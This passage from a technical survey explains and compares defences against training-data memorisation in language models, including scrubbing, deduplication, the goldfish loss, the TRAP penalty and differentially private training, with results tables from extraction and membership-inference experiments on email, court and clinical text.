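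Switching an expert off protects its data only from people who use the model through a service, because anyone who has the weights can switch it back on. Deletion is also less precise than in a datastore, since removing one patient's data means retraining the hospital's whole expert.

Within a hosted service, however, modules allow a form of access control over trained weights. The operator can activate an expert only for users who may read everything it was trained on. A hospital would then want a separate expert for each department, so that more of its staff qualify to use one. But each expert would learn from a smaller archive, and smaller training sets increased memorisation in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments.

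## Changing the data or the training objective

A provider that wants outsiders to use a model trained on private text can't rely on access control, so it has to limit what the weights retain. It can change the text before training, or change the training objective so that the model learns less about any single record. The methods in this section lack the formal guarantee of differential privacy, and the evidence that they work comes from tests against particular attacks.

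### Scrubbing

Scrubbing replaces identifiers before training starts. Lukas and colleagues run a tagger, a model trained to label identifiers, on each sentence of the archive and replace every item it marks with the same mask. Their tagger covers 21 classes of item, including names, phone numbers, dates, places, organisations and sums of money.

Gentler versions replace each name with a label for its type or a consistent pseudonym. A pseudonym preserves more meaning, but anyone who works out who it refers to can link every sentence that uses it to that person.

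Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and attacked it in three ways. In extraction, the attacker samples about four million tokens without a prompt and collects the identifiers. In reconstruction, the attacker has a training sentence with a name masked and tries to recover the name. In inference, the attacker also has a list of 100 candidates that includes the right one. They excluded identifiers that the public model could already produce.

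| | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP (ε = 8) | Scrubbing | Scrubbing and DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Identifiers extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct choices among 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing increased loss by 0.58 nats per token, somewhat more than the 0.44 from differential privacy. Both increases are larger than the 0.38-nat reduction that Huang and colleagues got by fine-tuning on Enron mail. But when Huang and colleagues removed identifiers from their emails and datastore, loss rose by less than 0.05 nats. They removed only phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses, whereas Lukas and colleagues also removed every date, place and name from court cases, which contain many of them.

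Most of the increase in perplexity probably comes from the identifiers themselves. When Lukas and colleagues masked the identifiers that the ordinary model generated, its perplexity also rose from 9 to 14. That leaves only ln(16/14) = 0.13 nats for any damage to the rest of the text. A provider can therefore avoid much of the increase by choosing carefully which classes of identifier to scrub. A summariser of court cases can probably do without names, but it will be much less useful if its training data contains no dates.

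The zeros in the table have the same weakness as Huang and colleagues' counts on cleaned emails. The same tagger scrubbed the text and counted the leaks, so it probably would not have counted any name it had failed to scrub. Lukas and colleagues accept that their figures are a lower bound. They cite a test on clinical text in which a tagger found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers.

A 97% recall is less reassuring when names repeat. In the Enron sample, each name appears about 12 times on average. If the tagger missed 3% of mentions at random, a name with 12 mentions would have a 31% chance of remaining in the data at least once. Misses are unlikely to be random, since a tagger that misses an unusual name once will tend to miss it every time. Fewer names would then remain, but each would keep most of its copies and so be easier to extract.

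Scrubbing also leaves the rest of the record in place. Membership inference still worked fairly well on the scrubbed model, with an AUC of 0.82, so the model had memorised much of the wording around the masks. No public tagger marks details like a description of someone's appearance, which can also identify them.

The team compared against scrubbing only on the court cases. Relative to ordinary training, differential privacy cut the share of identifiers extracted, from 7.2% to 2.3% on emails and from 13.6% to 6.5% on reviews of health providers.

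### Deduplication

Removing repeated text can reduce leakage without making prediction worse. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on a large collection of web pages and the other on the same collection without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. They drew a million samples from each model and counted the distinct 400-character stretches that matched the training data. The first model produced 1,427,212 and the second 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

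The effect is so large because leakage rose faster than the number of copies. Models generated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Lukas and colleagues found that doubling the number of copies of an identifier about doubled its leakage from fine-tuned models. Cutting ten copies to one would therefore reduce leakage by a factor of about 1,000 on the first estimate and about 10 on the second. The two teams studied different kinds of text and training, and nobody has yet reconciled the results.

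The models came from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). Kandpal and colleagues report that this paper found deduplication speeds up training and does not harm perplexity. This makes sense for web pages, since a hundredth copy of an advertisement teaches a model nothing about other pages. Deduplication is more likely to raise perplexity on a company's email, because memorised signatures and disclaimers help a model predict new messages, though few users would mind if it predicted disclaimers less well.

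Deduplication also misses much of what a company would want to hide. A signature shorter than 50 tokens stays in the data, as does a phone number that appears in many different sentences. A lower threshold would catch more of these but would also delete stock phrases. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which they say should never be in training data.

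Membership inference can also still detect some of the text that remains after deduplication. In Kandpal and colleagues' test, an attack that used a reference model was almost as accurate on the deduplicated model's output (AUC 0.87) as on the ordinary model's (0.88). Doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the rate at which a model regenerated training text, regardless of how many copies of the text were in the data, so a provider that deduplicates its archive and then trains for longer loses part of the benefit.

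### The goldfish loss

Instead of deleting text, a provider can leave some tokens out of the training objective. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, call this the goldfish loss. The model reads the whole passage, but about one token in k does not count towards the loss:

goldfish loss = −(1/|G|) · Σ Gᵢ · ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

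Gᵢ is 1 if token i counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. When the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each token it was never trained to predict, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the passage.

If the choice of tokens changed at every pass, the model would eventually learn them all. Hans and colleagues therefore compute each Gᵢ by hashing the 13 tokens before it. The same 13 tokens always give the same result, so every copy of a passage has the same gaps.

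They trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast at eight billion parameters. After 128 exposures, the model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced most test passages almost perfectly, with ROUGE-L scores above 0.95, while scores with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), the goldfish loss also worked on models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The 405-billion-parameter model recited slightly more as training went on, probably because it had already learned the tokens that the loss leaves out during pretraining.

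The drawback is that the model learns from fewer tokens. With k = 4, Hans and colleagues needed 26.7 billion tokens of text to reach the validation loss that ordinary training reached with 20 billion. This is a bigger problem for a hospital, which cannot produce a third more patient notes, than for a developer who can add more web text.

The protection is stronger for longer passages, because each skipped token adds another chance of a wrong guess. In an example from the paper, a model gives each learned token a probability of 0.999 and each skipped token 0.95, with k = 3. The chance of reciting 256 tokens falls from 77% to 1%, but for 16 tokens it falls only from 98% to 75%.

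A phone number is short, but its digits are hard to guess. If each of ten digits is one token and k = 4, the chance that the mask skips none of them and the model learns the whole number is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. In another 19% of cases, the model misses only one digit, which an attacker can find in at most ten guesses.

Numbers that appear in several emails are less protected. Since the hash looks back 13 tokens, different wording before the number changes the mask for all ten digits. With two such emails, each digit has a one-in-sixteen chance of being skipped both times, so the model is trained to predict every digit of about 52% of numbers. Hans and colleagues warn of this weakness for near-duplicate passages. They offer no guarantee, and a membership inference attack based on compression still identified more than 60% of training passages while wrongly flagging 0.1% of passages outside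 the training data.

### Penalising what a twin model cannot predict

The goldfish loss skips tokens regardless of whether they are private. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead penalise the tokens that a model seems to have memorised. Their method, TRAP, uses the target reference advantage (TRA), the amount by which a model's log-probability for a token exceeds that of a twin trained on the other half of the archive. The loss on each token becomes

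loss = −ln p_target + w · max(0, TRA − c)

Here w sets the strength of the penalty, and c is a threshold that is zero in most of their experiments. The method does not require anyone to label the private tokens.

Below the threshold, the model learns as usual. Above it, the penalty multiplies the token's gradient by 1 − w. Suppose an email contains the word "Regards" and, later, a 7 in a phone number:

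| Token | Target's probability | Twin's probability | TRA | Gradient at w = 0.5 | At w = 1 | At w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Regards" | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.03 | Full | Full | Full |
| "7" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 | Half | None | Reversed |

The target can keep improving at "Regards" because both models have learned how emails end, but only the target was trained on the phone number. At w = 0.5 it still memorises the 7, but more slowly. At w = 2 the loss on that token is 0.22 + 2 × 2.08 = 4.38. The loss would fall to 2.30 if the probability returned to 0.10, so training pushes the target back towards the twin's prediction.

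If every token in a secret of L tokens stays below the threshold c, the target assigns the secret at most e^(L·c) times the probability that the twin does. For ten tokens and c = 0.05, that limit is 1.65 times. The penalty encourages tokens to stay below the threshold but cannot ensure that they all do.

### How the defences compare

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared TRAP with adapters, differentially private training, the goldfish loss and about a dozen other methods, most of them designed to prevent overfitting. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They varied each method's strength and plotted its frontier, the lowest leakage it reached at each level of held-out loss. They measured leakage by separation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) and took the worst of up to four scores.

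The table gives held-out loss in nats, then separation. For adapters, DP and TRAP, it shows settings that brought separation down to about 0.2. The MedCase models were trained on only 20 cases.

| Method | Essays, Pythia 1B | MedCase, Pythia 1B | MedCase, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2.68 / 0.63 | 2.28 / 0.90 | 1.62 / 0.56 |
| Goldfish loss, k = 3 | 2.70 / 0.46 | 2.34 / 0.69 | – |
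| Adapter | 2.68 / 0.27 | 3.11 / 0.24 | 2.91 / 0.20 |
| DP (ε = 64, 16 and 2) | 2.81 / 0.18 | 3.93 / 0.18 | 3.03 / 0.19 |
| TRAP | 2.68 / 0.21 | 2.92 / 0.24 | 2.06 / 0.17 |

Weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, left the MedCase losses the same as in ordinary training and did little to reduce memorisation. Most of the other remedies had similar results. They respond to large gradients, high losses or confident predictions, but a token can have any of these without being memorised, either because it is difficult or because the model has learned a real pattern.

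TRAP had the best frontier on MedCase. On the essays, an adapter did nearly as well as TRAP, and combining the two did better than either alone, with a loss of 2.69 and a separation of 0.17. An adapter limits how much the model can store, while TRAP's penalty influences what it stores, which may explain why they combine well.

TRAP's effect on loss depends heavily on the task. On the essays, it removed most of the separation and barely raised the loss. According to the paper's abstract, the same is true of the clinical cases, but there the billion-parameter model's loss rose by 0.64 nats, compared with 0.83 for an adapter and 1.65 for differential privacy. With only 20 cases of its own, the twin has learned little about diagnosis, so the penalty probably also suppresses useful things that the target learned. The larger Llama model did better, and a milder penalty cut its separation to 0.30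 while raising its loss by only 0.09 nats.

Small differences in the table mean little. With 20 secrets, a separation of up to about 0.26 on MedCase could be due to chance. On the essays, two strengths of weight decay gave the same loss but separations of 0.63 and 0.37, probably because the runs stopped at different epochs. Leakage on the essays can double between two epochs with almost equal loss.

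TRAP succeeded most clearly on the 20 random numbers hidden among 2,000 ordinary examples, where early stopping had failed. For the 160-million-parameter model, a large adapter alone had a separation of 0.51. Adding TRAP reduced it to 0.14, about the level of a model with no fine-tuning, and raised the loss by about a thousandth of a nat. Shrinking the adapter to the smallest size without TRAP reduced separation to 0.17 but raised the loss more. Differential privacy reached similar levels, but with at least four times the ordinary model's loss.

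### What TRAP leaves open

TRAP uses half of the archive to train the twin, so the released model learns only from the other half. TRAP still had a better frontier than the other methods had when trained on the whole archive. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest training two models that each serve as the other's twin, which would leave no data unused. Apart from training the twin, the extra computing is modest. In the main version, the twin trains without any penalty, so it memorises its half as an ordinary model would, and the provider has to keep it as secret as the archive.

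TRAP does not penalise secrets that appear in both halves, such as a phone number in a signature, because their advantage is close to zero. This is a more serious problem, since repeated secrets are the most at risk. A company could reduce it by splitting its mail by sender, but forwarded messages would still appear in both halves, so deduplication is worth doing first.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Some of the defence's strongest settings overcorrected and made training secrets less probable than unseen ones. An attacker who knew this could look for unusually improbable values, so the team counts separation in either direction. An attacker might do better by training similar models and comparing them with the released one.

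### Identifiers the model never had to predict

In many applications, the model takes private text as input, but the training loss is computed only on the answer. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model to write a follow-up plan from a discharge summary that contains the patient's name. Because the name is part of the input, the model is not trained to predict it.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether such names leak anyway. They trained Llama models on 26,306 German discharge summaries, using adapters, and compared four defences:

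- differentially private training
- unlearning, which trains the finished model to give less probability to a list of names
- a regulariser that applies the same pressure during training
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the finished model to prefer a passage with masked names to the original

None of the names in the test were used for unlearning. The attacker gave the model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and took the most likely continuation. The table shows results for the one-billion-parameter model, averaged over repeated training runs. The task score measures how close the plans are in meaning to the doctors' own. The table omits the regulariser because it failed badly in its single run, in which the model produced 142 names thousands of times.

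| Training | Task score | Correct names | Distinct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.52 | 25 | 15 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 45.6 | 14.0 |
| DP | 0.70 | 27.3 | 13.0 |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 29.0 | 13.8 |
| DPO | 0.72 | 31.0 | 13.0 |

Szep and colleagues' conclusion that even the best defences removed only about 40% of direct memorisation seems too pessimistic. Without fine-tuning, the model had never seen the summaries but still got 25 names right, presumably by guessing from the context and the first letter. Ordinary fine-tuning added about 21 correct answers, and differential privacy removed all but two of these.

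The number of distinct names hardly changed in any row. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model repeat the same few names more often rather than reveal new ones, so this test gives little evidence that names in the input leaked. However, the attack was simple, and the team found that more elaborate prompts could extract more.

With the eight-billion-parameter model, the ranking changed. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 48 correct names, differential privacy 50 and unlearning 51, while DPO gave only 3, with a drop in task score from 0.74 to 0.70. These are single runs, but the gap is large. Since the same model got 83 names right before any fine-tuning, DPO must have trained it to avoid writing names in general, and may not have removed the information from the weights. This could matter a great deal to a hospital that releases the weights, because further training might make the model write names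 again, but it matters little to one that serves the model through an API.

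## Training with differential privacy

Unlike scrubbing, the goldfish loss and TRAP, differential privacy (DP) provides a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. The guarantee does not directly limit what the model can repeat, so how well it protects a phone number depends on how many records contain the number and how hard the number is to guess.

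### The definition

Suppose a provider trains a model on an archive D, and then again on D′, the same archive with one record added or removed. Training involves random choices, so each archive could produce many different models. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of archives and every set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

An outcome can be anything that depends on the finished model, such as "the model outputs Dana's phone number". Suppose the probability of this outcome is one in a million when Dana's email is not in the archive. With the email included, and ignoring δ, the probability is at most 2.7 in a million at ε = 1 and about 3,000 in a million (0.3%) at ε = 8. The second number, δ, is a small extra allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure DP.

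The provider also chooses what counts as a record, which can matter as much as ε. Ronaghi and colleagues' archive has about 14 notes per patient. If each note is a record and ε = 1, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes weakens to ε = 14, because the ε values for separate records add up. Treating all of a patient's notes as one record avoids this but leaves far fewer records to train on.

### One training step

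DP-SGD is the usual way to train a model with this guarantee. Take a model with only two weights and a batch of three emails:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each email. Suppose these are (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −0.5), with lengths of 5, 0.6 and 0.5.
2. Clip any gradient longer than a set limit, here 1. The first shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), and the others stay the same.
3. Add the gradients together, which gives (1.2, 0.3).
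4. Add random noise to each number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the draws are −0.4 and 0.9, the result is (0.8, 1.2).
5. Divide by the batch size to get (0.27, 0.40), and use this to update the weights.

After clipping, no email can change the sum by more than 1, however unusual it is, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. Each step still reveals a little, and the total grows over training. Accounting software calculates ε from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the archive in each batch. A smaller share lowers ε because an attacker can't tell which batches contained a given email. A provider usually picks ε first and uses the software to calculate the noise needed.

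### Why noise raises perplexity

In the example, the clipped gradients would mostly have changed the first weight, but with the added noise, the update mostly changes the second. Such errors tend to cancel out over many steps, but extra steps use up more of the privacy budget. Clipping has a drawback too, because it shrinks the largest gradients, which often come from unusual text that the model has the most to learn from.

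Large batches help because the noise does not grow with the batch. If a batch has 1,000 times as many emails with the same gradient, the sum of the gradients is 1,000 times as large, but the noise is the same size. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient, to predict how well a model will learn.

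Training with DP can involve very large batches. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with DP, using batches of about 518,000 text sequences. Clipping limited the length of the average gradient to 1, and the noise in that average had a length of about 0.04 across the billion weights. With the same noise and a batch of 64, the noise in the average would have had a length of about 300.

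A hospital can't copy this directly. Each VaultGemma batch contained roughly one in 25,000 of the sequences in its dataset of about 13 trillion tokens. The same share of Ronaghi and colleagues' 378,035 notes would be 15. But a hospital that starts from a publicly trained model needs far fewer steps than VaultGemma's 100,000, so it can use a larger share of its archive in each one. The model has already learned grammar and most medical vocabulary, and the noisy steps only have to teach it what is particular to the hospital's notes. In 2022, Li, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* that large pretrained models and suitable training settings could recover much of the accuracy that earlier attempts had lost.

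Private fine-tuning does not protect the text used in pretraining, however. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling the fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security, because it may already have memorised personal details from the web.

### What the guarantee says about extraction

Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained with DP can still be open to extraction, and that a model can be safe from extraction without satisfying DP. DP limits how much one record can raise the probability of an output, while extraction depends on how probable the output is overall. A model trained with DP can still output a famous passage, because it would probably have done so even if any one copy had been missing from the training data. A record could also make a secret a billion times as likely and still leave its probability at one in a trillion, which violates pure DP for any ε below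 about 20 but is of no use to an attacker. Liu and colleagues found examples of both patterns among short Enron fragments when they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning.

Che and colleagues show that DP does limit extraction when the secret is hard enough to guess. Their attacker can send any number of prompts but must finish with a list of at most m guesses. Let κ be the best chance of such a list containing the secret without help from the record that holds it. Under pure DP,

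chance of extraction ≤ the smaller of e^ε · κ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − κ)

Suppose an attacker knows the area code of a phone number but not the other seven digits, and those digits are random. There are ten million possibilities, or 23.3 bits of uncertainty, so one random guess is right with probability κ = 10⁻⁷. To keep the chance of extraction below 1%, e^ε can be at most 100,000, so ε can be at most about 11.5. For an attacker with 1,000 guesses, the limit on ε falls to about 4.6.

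Repetition weakens the guarantee much faster. If ten records contain the number, the simple group bound multiplies ε by ten, so ε must be below about 1.15 to keep the same 1% limit.

The table shows the most that pure DP allows an attacker with one guess to achieve. These are upper limits, not predictions.

| Secret | Chance without the record | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no diagnosis | 50% | 82% | 99.7% | 99.98% |
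| One of 100 equally likely conditions | 1% | 2.7% | 99.3% | 99.97% |
| Seven random digits in one record | 0.00001% | 0.00003% | 0.0015% | 0.03% |
| Seven random digits in ten records | 0.00001% | 0.2% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

DP-SGD normally has a δ above zero. For a number in a single record, this adds δ to the limit, so a typical value of 10⁻⁵ adds a thousandth of a percentage point. With k copies, the standard group bound multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 46,000 for ten copies at ε = 1.15. A δ of 10⁻⁵ then adds 46 percentage points, raising the limit from 1% to 47%. To bring it back to about 1%, the provider would need to lower ε to about 0.69 or choose a much smaller δ, such as 10⁻¹⁰, which makes the addition negligible.

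The two papers are compatible. Che and colleagues prove that if a model with a given DP guarantee leaks more than a chosen limit, κ must have been above a certain threshold. The memorised passages and predictable phrases that worry Liu and colleagues are easy to guess in this sense. The teams also count different things, since Liu and colleagues include any protected text a model outputs, even if it is widely known.

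The practical difficulty for a provider is working out κ. This is easy for random digits, but an attacker may need only a few guesses to find an email address made from a first and last name. Nobody can say how likely an attacker is to guess a sentence about a patient's divorce. Anything the attacker could learn from other records also counts towards κ, so a phone number that appears in a colleague's signature may have little protection.

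### Measured costs of private fine-tuning

Noor and colleagues measured how well differential privacy protects personal data and how much it reduces model performance, using the same fine-tuning experiments in which they studied repetition and clipping. The table comes from their broader test, in which they chose training settings for each model. The extraction figures are for email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. The last column gives the share of answers that listed exactly the right personal details in a passage.

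| Model | Training | Perplexity | Extracted | Sentence task | News task | Personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 1.043 | 94% | 87% | 93% | 98% |
| | DP, ε = 8 | 1.127 | 0% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Ordinary | 1.053 | 94% | 81% | 92% | 95% |
| | DP, ε = 8 | 1.180 | 0% | 73% | 86% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 1.065 | 69% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| | DP, ε = 8 | 1.373 | 0% | 48% | 77% | 47% |
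| VaultGemma-1B | Ordinary | 1.099 | 96% | 60% | 91% | 92% |
| | DP, ε = 8 | 1.265 | 0% | 38% | 84% | 63% |

Differential privacy raised the loss by 0.08 nats per token for Gemma-2 and 0.25 for LLaMA. LLaMA's drop on the sentence task is severe, since random guessing among the task's three answers would score 33%.

These perplexities are far below the 20.63 that Huang and colleagues measured on Enron mail, probably because Noor and colleagues' tasks have very predictable answers. The model names one of four news topics, chooses how two sentences relate, or copies personal details from a passage in its prompt. Noor and colleagues don't say which tokens they used to calculate perplexity, but values this close to 1 make sense if they used only the answers. They also report no perplexity for the models before fine-tuning, so these figures show how much DP raised perplexity but not what share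 of the gain from fine-tuning it removed.

No secret leaked at ε = 3, 5 or 8, even with 50 copies. In a separate experiment at ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts with greedy decoding or from ten random samples per secret. The privacy guarantee does not explain these results, because at ε = 8 the group bound for ten copies is ε = 80, which is too weak to rule out leakage. DP-SGD adds enough noise to withstand an attacker who knows every other record and can watch every training step. The attacker in these experiments had only the finished model and the words before each secret, so a stronger attack might recover something.

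Relaxing the privacy budget from 3 to 8 hardly improved the models. LLaMA's perplexity fell only from 1.394 to 1.373, so in this range a provider would lose little performance by choosing the stricter guarantee.

The training settings mattered more. In the ε = 5 experiment, Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for private and ordinary training. VaultGemma scored 48% on the news task with those settings, compared with 83% at the same ε in the broader test. Neither version leaked a secret. A provider that adds DP without changing its existing training settings may therefore lose far more performance than necessary.

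### Held-out loss and membership tests

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, report held-out loss both before and after fine-tuning, so their results do show how much of the gain survives. They trained all the weights of Pythia 1B and treated each 256-token chunk as a record. The losses are in nats per token:

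| Text | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP, ε = 8 | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with summaries | 2.747 | 2.251 | 2.457 | 58% |
| German Wikipedia | 2.732 | 2.511 | 2.726 | 3% |
| Enron emails | 2.388 | 2.375 | 2.397 | None |

Training on Enron could help very little because Pythia's pretraining data already included other emails from the same collection. The 58% is uncertain because a separate perplexity table in the paper does not match these losses and implies about 87%. Marek and colleagues used batches of at most 64 and chose settings that gave different training methods similar losses, so better tuning could probably keep more of the gain.

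The researchers tested extraction with canaries, measuring how highly the model ranked each one against 256 alternatives. The resulting score, called exposure, would be 1.44 by chance and is about 8 at most. On the chats and German text, full fine-tuning produced an average exposure of 6.33 for random canaries, and DP at ε = 8 reduced this to 1.60. In the paper's discussion, they describe data at ε = 8 as significantly vulnerable to extraction, but their exposure tables don't support this.

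The evidence of risk comes from membership inference. At ε = 8, an attacker with a "shadow" model, trained in the same way on another part of the same private dataset, achieved an average AUC of 0.73 on the chats and German text and 0.78 on text similar to the pretraining data. An attacker with only the public Pythia model for comparison did little better than chance, at 0.51 and 0.55 respectively.

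At ε = 8, a model can have a high membership score and a low extraction score. Che and colleagues prove that pure DP limits counterfactual memorisation, the difference that one record makes to a score between 0 and 1, to tanh(ε/2). This limit is 0.46 at ε = 1 but 0.999 at ε = 8, which is practically no limit. Yet at ε = 8, an attacker has at most a 0.03% chance of extracting seven random digits from a single record. Membership risk matters more to a hospital whose archive covers only HIV patients, because knowing that someone is in the archive reveals the diagnosis, than to a company protecting phone numbers.

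Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1, but some of the results behind this advice look wrong. At ε = 0.1 with a negligible δ, no test on the released model should reach an average AUC above about 0.53. With a random split, the limit would be about 0.60 even if the shadow model had trained on exactly the records the target left out. The paper reports AUCs as high as 0.80 for Pythia 1B and 0.90 for Pythia 1.4B. Either the training did not meet its stated guarantee or something other than training distinguished the target's training records from the rest.

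Following the advice would also greatly reduce the benefit of training on private text. Marek and colleagues trained Pythia 1B at ε = 0.1 with four methods on five datasets, leaving aside the chats, where the tables disagree. All 20 models predicted held-out text worse than Pythia did before fine-tuning. In this setup, a provider would do better not to train on its private text at all than to follow the advice.

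### Training a whole model privately

McKenna and colleagues worked out how to allocate a fixed amount of compute when training a model from scratch with DP. They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They used privacy accounting software to estimate the loss for other combinations of model size, batch size and privacy budget.

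With DP, the best model for a given amount of computing is usually at least ten times smaller than without it, which leaves more computing for large batches. Well-chosen combinations of settings needed 5 to 100 times less computing than baseline combinations to reach similar privacy and loss. Past a certain point, extra computing barely lowers the loss unless the provider also has more data or accepts a larger ε. A hospital at that point would benefit more from adding patients' records than from adding hardware.

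VaultGemma applied an updated version of this method. When Google released it in 2025, it was the largest model with public weights that anyone had trained from the start with DP. Its developers did not publish a perplexity, but they compared its benchmark scores with those of two ordinary models:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
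| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Private training is not the only cause of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe. Still, the largest relative drop is in general knowledge, as one would expect, because many facts appear in only a few documents and DP limits what a model can learn from any one of them. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found VaultGemma less accurate than Gemma 3 1B on all three of its datasets. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% for factual accuracy, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2.

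VaultGemma guarantees ε ≤ 2 with δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ for each record, a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Che and colleagues' bound implies that an attacker with one guess would have at most a 0.00007% chance of extracting seven random digits that appear in a single sequence. But some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts as a separate record. If all seven copies contain the digits, ε is effectively 14 and the limit rises to about 12%.

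Sinha and colleagues also prompted the model with 50-token passages from about a million training samples. It never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested did so at a detectable rate.

### Why the reported costs differ so much

DP added 0.08 nats of loss for Gemma-2 in Noor and colleagues' test but 1.65 for Pythia 1B on Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' medical cases. The difference is probably due mainly to the number of training records. The medical model trained on only 20 cases, so hiding what any one case contributed also hid much of the medical knowledge to be learned. Noor and colleagues had more than 80,000 training examples. Szep and colleagues had 26,306 discharge summaries, and DP reduced their smaller model's gain in task score by only about a tenth.

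How much of the gain remains under DP also depends on what the records have in common. Marek and colleagues' chats all consist of a conversation followed by its summary, a format Pythia had not seen in pretraining. Every record pushes the weights towards that format, so the shared signal adds up while the noise cancels out. German encyclopaedia articles have less in common, which may be why DP removed nearly all of the gain from training on them.

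A better pretrained model has less to learn from the noisy steps, which may partly explain why Gemma-2 lost much less than LLaMA. Training settings explain some of the remaining variation. VaultGemma, for example, has two different news scores at the same ε.

At a strict ε, a model trained with DP has to turn out much the same whether or not any one record is in the training data. DP therefore suits a company that wants a model to learn the general style of a million emails, but not a hospital that wants a model to learn from its only case of a rare disease.
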